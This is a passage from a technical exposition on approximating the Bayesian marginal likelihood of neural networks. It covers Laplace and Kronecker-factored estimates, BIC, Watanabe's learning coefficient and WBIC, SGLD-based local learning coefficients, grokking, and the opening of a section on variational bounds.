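log p(D) ≈ log p(D | w*) − ½ λ ‖w*‖² − ½ Σ log(1 + hᵢ/λ)

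The sum runs over P perpendicular directions in weight space, and hᵢ is the curvature that the data contribute along direction i. If the data make the posterior ten times narrower than the prior in some direction, then hᵢ = 99λ and that direction lowers the estimated log marginal likelihood by 2.3 nats. If the data contain no information about a direction, then hᵢ = 0 and that direction does not change the estimate.

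The approximation can be very accurate, as it is for the coin from the first section. For eight heads in ten tosses under a uniform prior, the peak is at 0.8, the log-likelihood there is −5.00 and H is 62.5. The estimated log marginal likelihood is −6.15, and the exact value is −6.20.

### The cost of the curvature matrix

For a network with ten million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Computing the determinant takes about 10²¹ operations. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) limited their full-matrix experiments to networks of up to 46,000 weights, the most they could manage on an A100, a powerful data-centre chip.

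Nearly everyone starts by simplifying the second derivatives. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the log-likelihood has two parts. One depends on how the outputs change with the weights and how the loss curves with the outputs. The other depends on the curvature of the network function itself, multiplied by the errors in the outputs. The Gauss–Newton approximation keeps only the first part:

H ≈ JᵀΛJ + λI

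J contains the derivative of every output on every training example with respect to every weight, and Λ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. The part of the Hessian that this approximation omits is small if the network fits the training labels closely or is nearly linear in its weights around the solution. The approximation also guarantees that H is positive definite for the usual loss functions. With the exact Hessian, H can have negative eigenvalues if training stopped before reaching a peak of the posterior, and then the Gaussian that the Laplace estimate requires doesn't exist.

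The Gauss–Newton matrix is as large as the Hessian, so using it requires further approximations. Suppose a network has ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a small output layer for ten classes, and is trained on 50,000 images. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Version | Memory | Operations for the determinant | Error relative to the full Gauss–Newton estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 400 TB | 10²¹ | None |
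| Kernel | 1 TB | 10¹⁷ | None |
| Kronecker-factored | 80 MB | 10¹⁰ | Usually slightly too low |
| Diagonal | 40 MB | 10⁷ | Too low, sometimes by a lot |
| Last layer only | 0.4 GB | 10¹² | No penalty for the other layers |

The kernel version uses an identity that turns the determinant of a matrix with one row per weight into the determinant of a matrix with one row per training output, here 500,000 rows. Each entry of this second matrix, the neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly two outputs respond to small changes in the weights. Filling in the matrix takes about 10¹⁸ operations, more than computing its determinant. This version is best for large networks with little data.

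The Kronecker-factored version ignores the curvature between weights in different layers. Within a layer, it approximates the curvature between two weights by the product of two averages. One measures how the inputs to the two weights vary together, and the other measures how the gradients at the units they feed vary together. A layer with a million weights then needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one with 10¹². If the eigenvalues of the two matrices are aᵢ and bⱼ, the layer's determinant is the product of all the terms aᵢbⱼ + λ.

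The diagonal version ignores interactions between weights, which can cause a large error. The first section split the single weight of the line y = wx into a sum of a million small weights, which leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged. Suppose the data contribute a curvature of 100 and the prior on w has precision 1. The full determinant gives a penalty of 2.3 nats however many pieces there are. With a million pieces, the diagonal version gives 50 nats, because it penalises each piece as if the data determined it separately.

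Lotfi and colleagues object that the Laplace estimate heavily penalises models with many weights, even when the models are simple. In this example, the objection applies to the diagonal version but not to the full version.

The last-layer version treats the earlier layers as fixed and includes no penalty for having fitted them to the same labels. It is therefore the score of a linear classifier whose inputs were chosen after seeing the data, which is a mild form of MacKay's Sure Thing.

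### The estimator of Immer and colleagues

*Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (Immer, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) combined these shortcuts into a method for modern image classifiers. The network trains as usual for several epochs. The method then goes through the training data once to compute the Kronecker factors or the diagonal, and adjusts each layer's prior precision in steps to raise the estimate. In the larger experiments it takes 100 steps at a time, which take little compute because they reuse the same eigenvalues. Training then resumes. The final estimate serves as a score for comparing architectures.

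Updating the Kronecker-factored estimate every ten epochs roughly doubled the training time. MacKay had instead retrained the network each time he updated the settings, which would take far too long for large networks.

The Kronecker version depends heavily on how the prior precision is added. A common shortcut called damping adds the square root of the prior precision to each of the two factors, instead of adding the precision to their product. With damping, the estimate for a fully connected network on MNIST fell from −0.158 to −2.199 nats per label, and the test log-likelihood fell from −0.053 to −0.141.

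MacKay had thought diagonal approximations were "no good", but Immer and colleagues found that they often worked well in their procedure, especially for convolutional networks. The values themselves were quite different from those of the Kronecker version:

| Dataset | Network | Kronecker-factored, nats per label | Diagonal, nats per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | −0.468 | −0.756 |
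| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | −0.401 | −0.570 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | −0.967 | −1.359 |
| CIFAR-10 | Residual | −0.717 | −0.876 |

The diagonal column uses a slightly different curvature matrix, built from the gradient of the loss on each example, and the networks in the two columns were trained separately. Both columns rank the networks in the same order. But for the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the columns differ by 0.17 nats per label, or about 10,000 nats over 60,000 images. That is more than twice the difference between the two architectures in the Kronecker column. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same approximation and its error is similar for both networks.

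### Estimates from small batches

Ordinary training can use a small batch at each step, but the Laplace estimate normally needs the whole training set, because its log-determinant term does not split into a sum over training examples. Using the curvature from one batch alone makes the penalty too small by an unknown amount.

*Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by dividing the training outputs into batches and setting the kernel entries between different batches to zero. The log-determinant then becomes a sum over batches, and one random batch gives an unbiased estimate of that sum.

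The result is a lower bound on the Laplace estimate because it penalises the same information more than once. Suppose a model has one weight with prior precision 1, and each of two batches contributes a curvature of 100. The correct penalty is 2.65 nats, but adding the penalties for the two batches gives 4.62. Larger batches give a tighter bound. The same paper also proves that ignoring interactions between layers, or between all weights, always lowers the estimate. There is no such proof for the Kronecker version, although it also lowered the estimate in the experiments.

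They checked these bounds on a problem small enough for the full calculation, using a convolutional network with about 16,000 weights and 1,000 MNIST digits. The Kronecker version nearly matched the full Gauss–Newton value. The diagonal version was much too low, and the prior precision that maximised it was far from the right one, though it did give the right setting for how much rotation of the digits the network should ignore. For the batch version, about 2% of the input–output pairs were enough to choose good settings. Because the reference value is itself a Laplace estimate, the test measures the error of the shortcuts, not the distance to the true marginal likelihood.

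For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the Laplace estimate was −0.79 nats per label with the full Kronecker version and −1.41 with a version that uses batches of 500 images and one output at a time. This difference totals 31,000 nats over the training set, but test accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%. An estimate can therefore be far too low and still tune a network fairly well.

The batch versions save the most time on settings that change how the network processes an image, such as which rotations it should ignore, where they were up to 25 times faster. They also ran on TinyImagenet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, with a ResNet-50 of about 23 million weights, a combination that earlier Laplace methods could not handle.

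### What current software can handle

*laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi et al., 2025) presents an open-source package for the numerical library JAX. It offers full, diagonal and low-rank curvature matrices, the last of which keep only the directions of greatest curvature. Users can restrict the calculation to the last layer or any other subset of the weights. The package works with products of the curvature matrix and a vector, so it only has to store the matrix if a user chooses the full version. The first release had no built-in Kronecker version, though users could supply their own.

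An older PyTorch package, laplace-torch, dates from 2021 and was still in use in November 2026. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, used it to fit the diagonal version to a small fully connected network. On a single chip with 24 GB of memory, they also fitted the Kronecker version to all layers of a plain convolutional network and the last-layer version to networks as large as ResNet-101. Fitting the full matrix is still infeasible for networks of ordinary size.

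### One peak out of many

Even an exact curvature matrix describes only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-parameter model. The data come from a Gaussian with mean sin(w) and variance 1, and the prior on w is uniform between −α and α. Because the sine function is periodic, every value of w that fits the data has copies at intervals of 2π.

If α becomes ten times larger, the prior density at each value of w falls by a factor of ten, but the interval contains ten times as many good values, so the marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Laplace estimate includes only one peak, so its logarithm falls by log 10, or 2.3 nats. With α = 10π there are ten full periods, and each typically has two values of w that fit equally well. The log estimate is then too low by log 20, or 3.0 nats, and with α = 100π by 5.3 nats. Choosing α by this estimate would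 therefore favour a narrower prior even though the marginal likelihood barely changes.

Neural networks have far more copies, because of the reorderings of hidden units described in the last section. If the copies do not overlap, a one-peak estimate is too low by 6,078 nats for a layer of 1,024 units and by 2,686 nats for a layer of 512, which biases the comparison towards the narrower layer by 3,392 nats. Adding the logarithm of the number of orderings corrects for this, but it does not account for the unknown number of solutions that compute different functions.

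One possible repair is to train the network several times, fit a Gaussian to each solution and add up the areas under the peaks. Eschenhagen and colleagues proposed such mixtures in 2021 to improve uncertainty estimates. In the sine example, a mixture over all the peaks eliminates the error. For a large network, it can add little to the log marginal likelihood. Ten equally good solutions add only log 10, or 2.3 nats, and if the solutions are not equally good, the sum is almost the same as its largest term. When Pal and Rai retrained one small network repeatedly on Fashion-MNIST, the estimates had a standard deviation of 884 nats. A mixture is therefore more useful for predictions, where combining a few different solutions can reduce their errors.

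### Flat directions

Some changes to the weights leave the training loss unchanged. When these changes follow a straight line in weight space, the Laplace estimate correctly adds no penalty for that direction. The estimate has errors when the paths of constant loss bend or cross.

The Laplace estimate can go wrong in the model y = w₁w₂x, for example when both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, the noise has a variance of 1, and the data show no relationship between x and y. The best fit has w₁w₂ = 0, which holds when either weight is zero, so the posterior is shaped like a cross. The MAP solution is at its centre, where both weights are zero. All the second derivatives of the likelihood are zero there, so the fitted Gaussian is the same as the prior and the estimate includes no complexity penalty.

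The exact penalty is above zero because the likelihood is low between the arms of the cross. It is 1.41 nats if the squares of the inputs add up to 100, and 3.15 nats if they add up to 10,000. The Laplace estimate is therefore too high, and its error grows with more data. In the sine example the estimate was too low, so we cannot treat it as an upper or lower bound. Separate large-sample formulas exist for degenerate posteriors of this kind.

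### Solutions that are not optima

The derivation assumed that the gradient is zero at the solution. In practice, people often stop training early, when the validation error stops improving, and noise in stochastic gradient descent prevents exact convergence anyway.

A coin that lands heads in all ten tosses shows how much the gradient can matter. Under the uniform prior, the MAP solution is a bias of 1, at the edge of the allowed range, where the likelihood is still rising. The Laplace formula gives a log marginal likelihood of −0.23, whereas the exact value is −2.40.

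One remedy is to keep the first-order term, which adds ½ gᵀH⁻¹g to the estimate, where g is the gradient. For the coin, this adds 5 nats and raises the estimated probability of the data to 118, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Immer and colleagues derived this correction in 2021 but found that it didn't help in practice, so they left it out and treated the gradient as zero. They think it fails because it moves the centre of the Gaussian far from the trained weights, much like a full step of Newton's method, which often diverges in neural networks.

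The problem is deeper in networks with normalisation layers. Antorán and colleagues point out that the training objective for these networks has no minimum, so no amount of training can reach one. Normalisation layers divide the values they receive by an estimate of their standard deviation, so multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number leaves the output unchanged. Shrinking these weights therefore always reduces the weight decay penalty without affecting the fit.

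Their solution is to change the model. They replace the network near its trained weights w̃ with a function that is linear in the weights:

f_lin(w) = f(w̃) + J (w − w̃)

With the standard losses and a Gaussian prior, this linear model has a single best setting of the weights, which convex optimisation can find. They use that setting in the prior term of the estimate and keep the curvature from the original point. They alternate between optimising the weights of the linear model and adjusting the prior precision until both converge. For normalised networks they also recommend a separate prior precision for each group of normalised weights, because otherwise the uncertainty depends on the arbitrary scale of those weights.

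They tested this on six small architectures and a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights. Both methods give the same mean output, so any difference in test log-loss comes from the uncertainty around it. For the ResNet-50 with normalisation layers and one precision per layer, the log-loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.567 with the usual estimate, 0.194 with theirs, and 0.109 with theirs and a simplified form of the linear model. Training the original network more thoroughly was no substitute, since the two methods' predictions differed more as training went on.

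These results show that using the linearised estimate gives better prior precisions, but not that the estimate is closer to the network's true marginal likelihood. It evaluates a linear model whose features come from a network already fitted to the training labels, so, like the last-layer version, it omits the penalty for learning those features. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning (2024)*, a thesis that includes this method, explicitly does not attempt to compute the exact evidence of a neural network.

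### Flat minima and the choice of coordinates

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the loss rises slowly around it. Many researchers have reported that flat minima generalise better than sharp ones. In 2018 Samuel Smith and Quoc Le used the Laplace estimate to explain this. If two solutions fit the training data equally well and have similar norms, the flatter one has smaller curvatures hᵢ, so it has a smaller penalty and a higher estimated marginal likelihood.

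In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised an objection to such explanations, and Pal and Rai apply it to the Laplace estimate. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 3 and divide its outgoing weights by 3, the network's function stays the same. But the curvature changes, and by choosing the factor we can make a minimum look as sharp as we like.

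Smith and Le argued that the evidence, unlike raw curvature, does not depend on how one parametrises a model. This is true of the exact marginal likelihood, provided the prior changes along with the parameters. It is also true of the Laplace estimate when the reparametrisation only rescales the parameters, because the changes in prior density and curvature then cancel.

Other changes of coordinates alter the estimate. If we describe the coin by the logarithm of the odds of heads rather than by its bias, the estimate for eight heads in ten changes from −6.15 to −6.23, although the model and the exact answer are the same. For ten heads, the estimate is −2.48, which is much closer to the exact −2.40 than the −0.23 we got using the bias, because the peak is no longer at the edge.

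In practice, people use the same Gaussian prior for whichever rescaled copy of the network they find by training, so the changes do not cancel. For example, suppose a network has a single ReLU unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. If the prior precision is 1 and the inputs are positive, with squares that sum to 100 times the noise variance, the penalty is 3.65 nats. Changing the weights to 3 and 1/3 leaves the function the same but raises the penalty to 7.96 nats.

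The exact marginal likelihood does not have this ambiguity, because its integral covers both copies. The second copy is also not a MAP solution, because weight decay favours the copy with equal weights. The objection therefore applies to networks whose training has not balanced the weights. The experiments below suggest that such networks occur in practice.

### Rescaled copies of ReLU networks

Pal and Rai measured the effect on a Fashion-MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 64 units. They made 20 copies with randomly rescaled units. The copies gave the same outputs up to rounding, but the diagonal Laplace estimates of their log marginal likelihoods spanned 34,700 nats. The standard deviation of these estimates was about ten times that of estimates from retrained networks. The prior precision that maximised each estimate varied by a factor of about four.

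The rescaling could reverse a choice between architectures. Pal and Rai compared networks with 64 and 128 units per hidden layer on CIFAR-10. When they rescaled the units of both networks mildly, the estimate always favoured the narrower one. When they rescaled the narrower network strongly and the wider one mildly, the estimate favoured the wider network in all 400 comparisons.

They remove this ambiguity by converting every copy to one standard form before computing the estimate. For each hidden unit, let s be the norm of its incoming weights, including the bias, and t the norm of its outgoing weights. The procedure rescales the unit so that

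s^(1−γ) = t^γ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 the two norms are equal, which gives the copy with the smallest total norm. Adjusting one unit affects the norms for units in neighbouring layers, so the procedure goes through the network repeatedly until the changes become negligible. In their experiments this never took more than 200 passes, although they have no general proof that it converges.

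After this conversion, the estimates for the 20 copies agreed to within 0.02 nats. On CIFAR-10, converting convolutional networks before fitting the Kronecker version reduced the test log-loss from 0.877 to 0.734 and left the accuracy almost unchanged. Nobody had deliberately rescaled these networks, so ordinary training must have left them unbalanced enough to worsen the log-loss.

The choice of γ remains ambiguous. For the Fashion-MNIST network, the estimate was about −47,000 with γ = 0.25, −49,500 with γ = 0.5 and −59,400 with γ = 1. Pal and Rai treat each value of γ as a different prior and choose the one with the highest estimate. But each value applies the same formula, with the same type of Gaussian prior, to a different copy of one network. For a given prior precision, the exact marginal likelihood would be the same for every copy, so differences of thousands of nats look more like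 approximation errors than evidence about priors. Choosing γ = 0.5 is better justified, because it selects the copy with the highest posterior density.

The method works only for ReLU and similar units, and it does not apply to whole networks with normalisation layers, so Pal and Rai could use it on ResNets only with the last-layer version. In that case, training had already balanced the weights. The estimate for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 was −10,011 as trained and −10,032 after conversion with γ = 0.5, whereas randomly rescaled copies averaged about −27,000.

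## Large-sample formulas and the learning coefficient

The Laplace estimate requires the determinant of an enormous matrix. With enough data, a much simpler formula can replace the estimate, because most of its terms stop growing.

### The Bayesian information criterion

In the Laplace estimate, the log-likelihood is a sum over n data points, so it grows with n, while the log prior density at the solution stays roughly constant. The curvature that the data contribute is also a sum over points. With P parameters, the determinant of the curvature matrix H therefore grows like n^P, and −½ log det H contributes −(P/2) log n plus a constant. Dropping everything that stays constant leaves

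log p(D) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (P/2) log n

where ŵ is the parameter setting with the highest likelihood. Gideon Schwarz published this formula in 1978 as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For eight heads in ten tosses it gives −5.00 − 1.15 = −6.15, and the exact answer is −6.20. This is partly luck, because the dropped terms almost cancel for this coin.

The prior is one of the terms that BIC drops. In the earlier Gaussian example, the exact penalty rose from 2.3 to 6.9 nats as the prior widened, but the BIC penalty is 2.3 nats for every prior width. BIC therefore avoids the problem with vague priors, but it can't be used to choose a prior.

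### Why the formula fails for networks

For a network with ten million weights and 50,000 training images, the BIC penalty is about 54 million nats. Guessing uniformly among ten classes requires no weights and has a total log-loss of about 115,000 nats. By this criterion, any network with more than about 21,000 weights is worse than guessing, even if it fits every label perfectly.

The derivation assumed that the data constrain every direction in weight space more tightly as n grows. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the expected loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. All other models are singular, including neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, list some of the reasons. If a ReLU unit never activates on the data, its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units have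 the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

BIC adds 5.4 nats for each of these free directions, although the data never narrow the posterior along them. Counting only directions with positive curvature wouldn't fix the formula, because the earlier model y = w₁w₂x has none at its MAP solution, yet its exact penalty grows with the amount of data.

### The learning coefficient

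The mathematician Sumio Watanabe replaced curvature with volume. Let K(w) be the expected log-loss of the weights w on a new point, minus the lowest value any weights can reach. Over a dataset of n points, weights with K(w) below 1/n lose less than about one nat in total, so they fit almost as well as the best weights. The marginal likelihood is then roughly the best likelihood times the prior probability that K(w) < 1/n. This extends MacKay's width picture from an interval to a region of any shape.

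For small ε, the prior probability that K(w) < ε is proportional to

ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. Setting ε = 1/n suggests the expansion that Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, uses as a starting point:

log p(D) = log p(D | w₀) − λ log n + (m − 1) log log n + terms that do not grow

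Here w₀ is a setting of the weights that minimises expected loss. In a regular model, the region where K(w) < ε has a width proportional to √ε in each of P directions, so its volume is proportional to ε^(P/2). Therefore λ = P/2 and m = 1, which gives the BIC penalty.

Suppose the model is y = w₁w₂x plus noise with variance 1, every input is 1 or −1, and both weights have standard Gaussian priors. If the true slope is zero, K(w) = w₁²w₂²/2. The prior probability that K(w) is below ε is proportional to √ε log(1/ε) for small ε, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The table gives the penalties in nats when the data show no relationship between x and y.

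| Data points | Exact | BIC | Watanabe's growing terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 4.61 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 3.15 | 9.21 | 2.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.10 | 13.82 | 4.28 |

The error of the last column settles at 0.92 nats, while that of BIC keeps growing.

Deep linear networks give a larger example. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for their learning coefficient at any depth. Suppose every layer has 100 units and the true function is a matrix of rank 10. All the networks below can compute the same functions.

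| Layers of weights | Number of weights | BIC coefficient (P/2) | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 3,987.5 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 3,650 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3,177.5 |

Adding layers lowers the λ log n penalty, because deeper networks have more ways to produce a low-rank matrix. With 50,000 examples, the second layer reduces this penalty by about 11,000 nats, whereas the BIC penalty would increase by 54,000.

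The learning coefficient measures how easily a particular model produces a function, so a low coefficient does not mean that the function is simple in any general sense. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, show this with a model that has one weight w between 0 and 1 and outputs w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. The coefficient λ is 1/2 if the true function is the identity but only 1/16 if it is the lookup table, because w⁸ is almost flat near zero and many settings of w there give nearly the same output.

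### From log n to test loss

Each new point changes the log marginal likelihood by the test log-likelihood, on average. Since log(n + 1) − log n is close to 1/n, the expansion leads to the λ/n rule mentioned earlier:

expected test log-loss ≈ lowest possible loss + λ/n

The same coefficient therefore multiplies log n in the negative log marginal likelihood and 1/n in the expected test loss. With 50,000 examples, the one-layer linear network above has an expected excess loss of 0.10 nats per example and the two-layer network has 0.08.

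*Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that the constant term in the expansion has no effect on the test loss. The penalty for a vague prior is a constant of this kind, which is why the prior changed the marginal likelihood so much and the predictions so little in the Gaussian example. The paper also describes optimising the marginal likelihood and optimising the test loss as incompatible, because the penalty on λ has weight log n in the first and weight 1 in the second, when the test loss is scaled up to n points.

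Suppose, for example, that a larger model can reach a loss 0.05 nats per point lower than a smaller one, but its λ is higher by 1,000. The larger model has the lower expected test loss once 0.05n exceeds 1,000, which happens at 20,000 points. It has the higher marginal likelihood only once 0.05n exceeds 1,000 log n, at about 248,000 points. For any dataset between these sizes, the smaller model has the higher marginal likelihood but also the higher expected test loss.

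Lotfi and colleagues' example with sine and cosine waves fits this pattern well. The test losses cross at about 50 data points, and the same calculation then predicts that the marginal likelihoods cross at about 280, close to the 297 they found. Agreement this close must be partly due to chance, because the calculation ignores the constant terms.

Watanabe (2022) also warns in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the model and prior with the best marginal likelihood differ from those with the best test loss.

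### What the theory assumes

Watanabe's expansion assumes that the data points are independent, that the weights are confined to a bounded region, and that all the best weight settings give the same predictions. It also assumes that the log-likelihood is an analytic function of the weights, meaning that it can be written as a power series near every point. ReLU networks do not obviously meet this last condition, because a ReLU has a kink at zero.

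Another condition limits the noise in comparing good weights with the best ones. For weights near the best, the average squared difference in log-loss from the best weights must be at most a constant times the average difference. This holds automatically if the model contains the true distribution or is regular. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

The expansion describes the limit of large n for a fixed model. It does not show how large n must be to approach that limit, and a network with ten million weights trained on 50,000 images may be far from it. The terms that do not grow with n can still be very large if every weight contributes to them.

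### A posterior at temperature log n

Calculating λ exactly requires difficult algebraic geometry and the true distribution, which is unknown in practice. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes for polynomials, but only those in two parameters. Watanabe's 2012 paper instead estimates the marginal likelihood from the training data, using a posterior that gives the data less weight.

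Raise the likelihood to a power β before multiplying it by the prior. With β = 0 the result is the prior, and with β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. Physicists would call 1/β the temperature. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) gives a short derivation of the method:

1. Let F(β) be the logarithm of the prior average of the likelihood raised to the power β. Then F(0) = 0 and F(1) = log p(D).
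2. The slope of F at β is the average log-likelihood over the posterior with that β.
3. By the mean value theorem, the slope at some β between 0 and 1 equals log p(D) exactly.

Watanabe proved that this ideal β approaches 1/log n. At inverse temperature β, the total log-loss on the training data exceeds its value at w₀ by about λ/β on average, so β = 1/log n gives the required λ log n. His widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) is the average total log-loss at that temperature. It estimates −log p(D) from one posterior and doesn't require knowing λ.

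For eight heads in ten tosses, WBIC estimates the log marginal likelihood as −5.94, while the exact value is −6.20. WBIC sets β to 1/log n, which is 0.43 here, but the β that gives the exact value is about 0.32. Ten tosses are very few for a large-sample method. In singular models, WBIC also has a random error. If the model contains the true distribution, the standard deviation of this error is below √(λ log n / 2) for large n. For the two-layer linear network with 50,000 examples, this bound is about 150 nats, which is small compared with the penalty of 43,000.

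### Sampling around one solution

WBIC still needs samples from the whole posterior, including every region of weights that fits well. For a large network this is far beyond current samplers. Lau and colleagues therefore define a local learning coefficient, which applies the volume formula only to weights near a chosen solution w*. Their estimator is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average training loss near w* − training loss at w*)

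The loss is averaged over a posterior at temperature log n, with an added Gaussian term that favours weights near w*. If the loss per image over 50,000 images is 0.01 at w* and averages 0.11 under this posterior, λ̂ is about 462 and the penalty λ̂ log n is 5,000 nats.

Lau and colleagues sample from this posterior using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch, moves the weights slightly downhill and towards w*, and adds Gaussian noise whose variance equals the step size. They discard the early steps and average the loss over the rest.

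The true local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss, so it avoids the problem that Pal and Rai found with rescaled copies of ReLU networks. But the sampler used to estimate it depends on the scale of the weights. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, got consistent estimates for rescaled networks only after adjusting the step sizes for different weights.

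Estimating the learning coefficient can take as much computation as training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Lau and colleagues ran 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048 images in some experiments, or about 123 passes through the training set for one estimate. Full-gradient samplers would need much more computation. On a small ReLU network, Furman and Lau found that SGLD agreed closely with a full-gradient sampler for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and that SGLD's speed advantage grew with the size of the dataset.

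### Tests against known coefficients

Deep linear networks provide the best test of the estimates' accuracy, because their learning coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with about a thousand to 100 million weights, and their estimates closely followed Aoyagi's formula. The estimates remained accurate at solutions found by ordinary training. But the formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, and Lau and colleagues made their estimates at randomly chosen ones, so they had only a lower bound to compare them with, not the exact answer.

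Hitchcock and Hoogland fixed this by constructing solutions whose local coefficients they could calculate exactly. For networks of up to about 10,000 weights, they used both typical solutions and the most degenerate ones. For larger networks, up to 100 million weights, they used only the most degenerate ones. They compared five samplers.

Every sampler's estimates were accurate on average at some step size. But when plain SGLD was run on networks of about ten million weights, a significant share of the runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks more accurately. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at typical solutions but underestimated at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers overestimated at typical solutions,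 and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this.

These errors are a serious problem for comparing models. If λ is about 4,000 and n is 50,000, a 5% error in λ changes the log marginal likelihood by more than 2,000 nats. If the step size is too small, the sampler does not spread out fully and the estimate is low. If it is too large, the estimate can be high or the weights can diverge. On a small language model with no known coefficient, SGLD could return plausible but wrong values without obvious warning. The RMSProp version of SGLD failed visibly when its step size was too large.

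No theorem guarantees that these samplers work for deep networks. The standard proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast for the proofs to apply. An unusually large step can then lead to an even larger one.

### Delayed generalisation

Most recent work uses the local coefficient to follow training rather than to compare architectures. On a ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the coefficient and raised test accuracy, even when the training loss was near zero. This supports a link between the coefficient and generalisation within one architecture. Lau and colleagues did not know the true coefficients, so they could interpret only the differences between runs.

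Local learning coefficients are also used to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only after much more training. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) estimated these coefficients and had to tune SGLD to keep it numerically stable.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, studied networks that learn to add two numbers modulo a prime p. They propose that training first reaches a memorising solution with a high learning coefficient, then moves to a generalising solution with a lower one. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the coefficient, estimated from training data alone and averaged over 100 runs, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy increased. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues,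 a measure of curvature, was a less reliable guide. It followed the coefficient at first but rose again after the network had generalised, while the coefficient kept falling.

Cullen and colleagues' formulas fit this explanation less well. For these settings, they give the memorising solution a coefficient between about 2,800 and 27,100. The general formula for the later solution gives a higher value, ½ × 1,024 × (3 × 53 − 1), or about 80,900. They point out that this value is lower if the network effectively uses fewer distinct hidden units. By their formula, the network could use at most 343 for the value to fall below the top of the memorising range, and at most 35 for it to fall below the bottom.

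They also found that the final coefficient grew in proportion to the width of the hidden layer, although networks of every width eventually generalised. Ranking networks by coefficient would therefore put the narrowest first, even though the wider ones generalise too. The theory also concerns a growing dataset, whereas grokking happens on a fixed dataset as training continues. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the posterior and the behaviour of gradient descent is still incomplete.

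### One solution and the whole marginal likelihood

The integral over a neighbourhood of w* is part of the integral over all weights, so its logarithm is a lower bound on log p(D). The local coefficient gives only the log n term of that logarithm. It leaves out the log prior density at w*, which hardly matters as n goes to infinity but can amount to millions of nats in a network with millions of weights. The sampler's Gaussian pull does not supply this term because it is centred on the trained weights, whereas the network's prior is centred on zero.

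The estimate also leaves out other solutions. The reordered copies of a network, for example, raise the log marginal likelihood without changing the local coefficient. Solutions that compute different functions may also matter, and which of them dominates depends on n. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 nats lower per point than another but a coefficient higher by 10, and their constant terms are equal. With 50,000 points, the solution with the lower coefficient has about e⁵⁸ times as much posterior mass as the other. With 200,000 points, the better-fitting solution has about e⁷⁸ times as much.

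The learning coefficient of the whole model is the lowest local coefficient among its best solutions. If w* is one of these solutions, its local coefficient may be higher, because training may have stopped at a less degenerate one. Training may also have stopped at a solution that is not among the best. The local coefficient is therefore better suited to comparing solutions within one network than to estimating the marginal likelihoods of different architectures.

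## Variational bounds and sampling estimates

The Laplace estimate and the local learning coefficient describe the posterior around one solution. Variational methods instead fit a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation, which gives a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. Sampling methods draw many settings of the weights and use them to estimate the marginal likelihood.

### The variational bound and its gap

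Let Q be any distribution over the weights. Bayes' rule in logarithms holds at every w, so it still holds after averaging over Q:

log p(D) = (average of log p(D | w) over Q) − KL(Q, prior) + KL(Q, posterior)

If Q is the posterior, the last term is zero and we recover the fit-minus-penalty identity. For any other Q, the last term is positive. Dropping it leaves the variational bound, also called the evidence lower bound or ELBO, which is lower than log p(D) by KL(Q, posterior). Since log p(D) does not depend on Q, changing Q to raise the bound reduces this KL divergence by the same amount.

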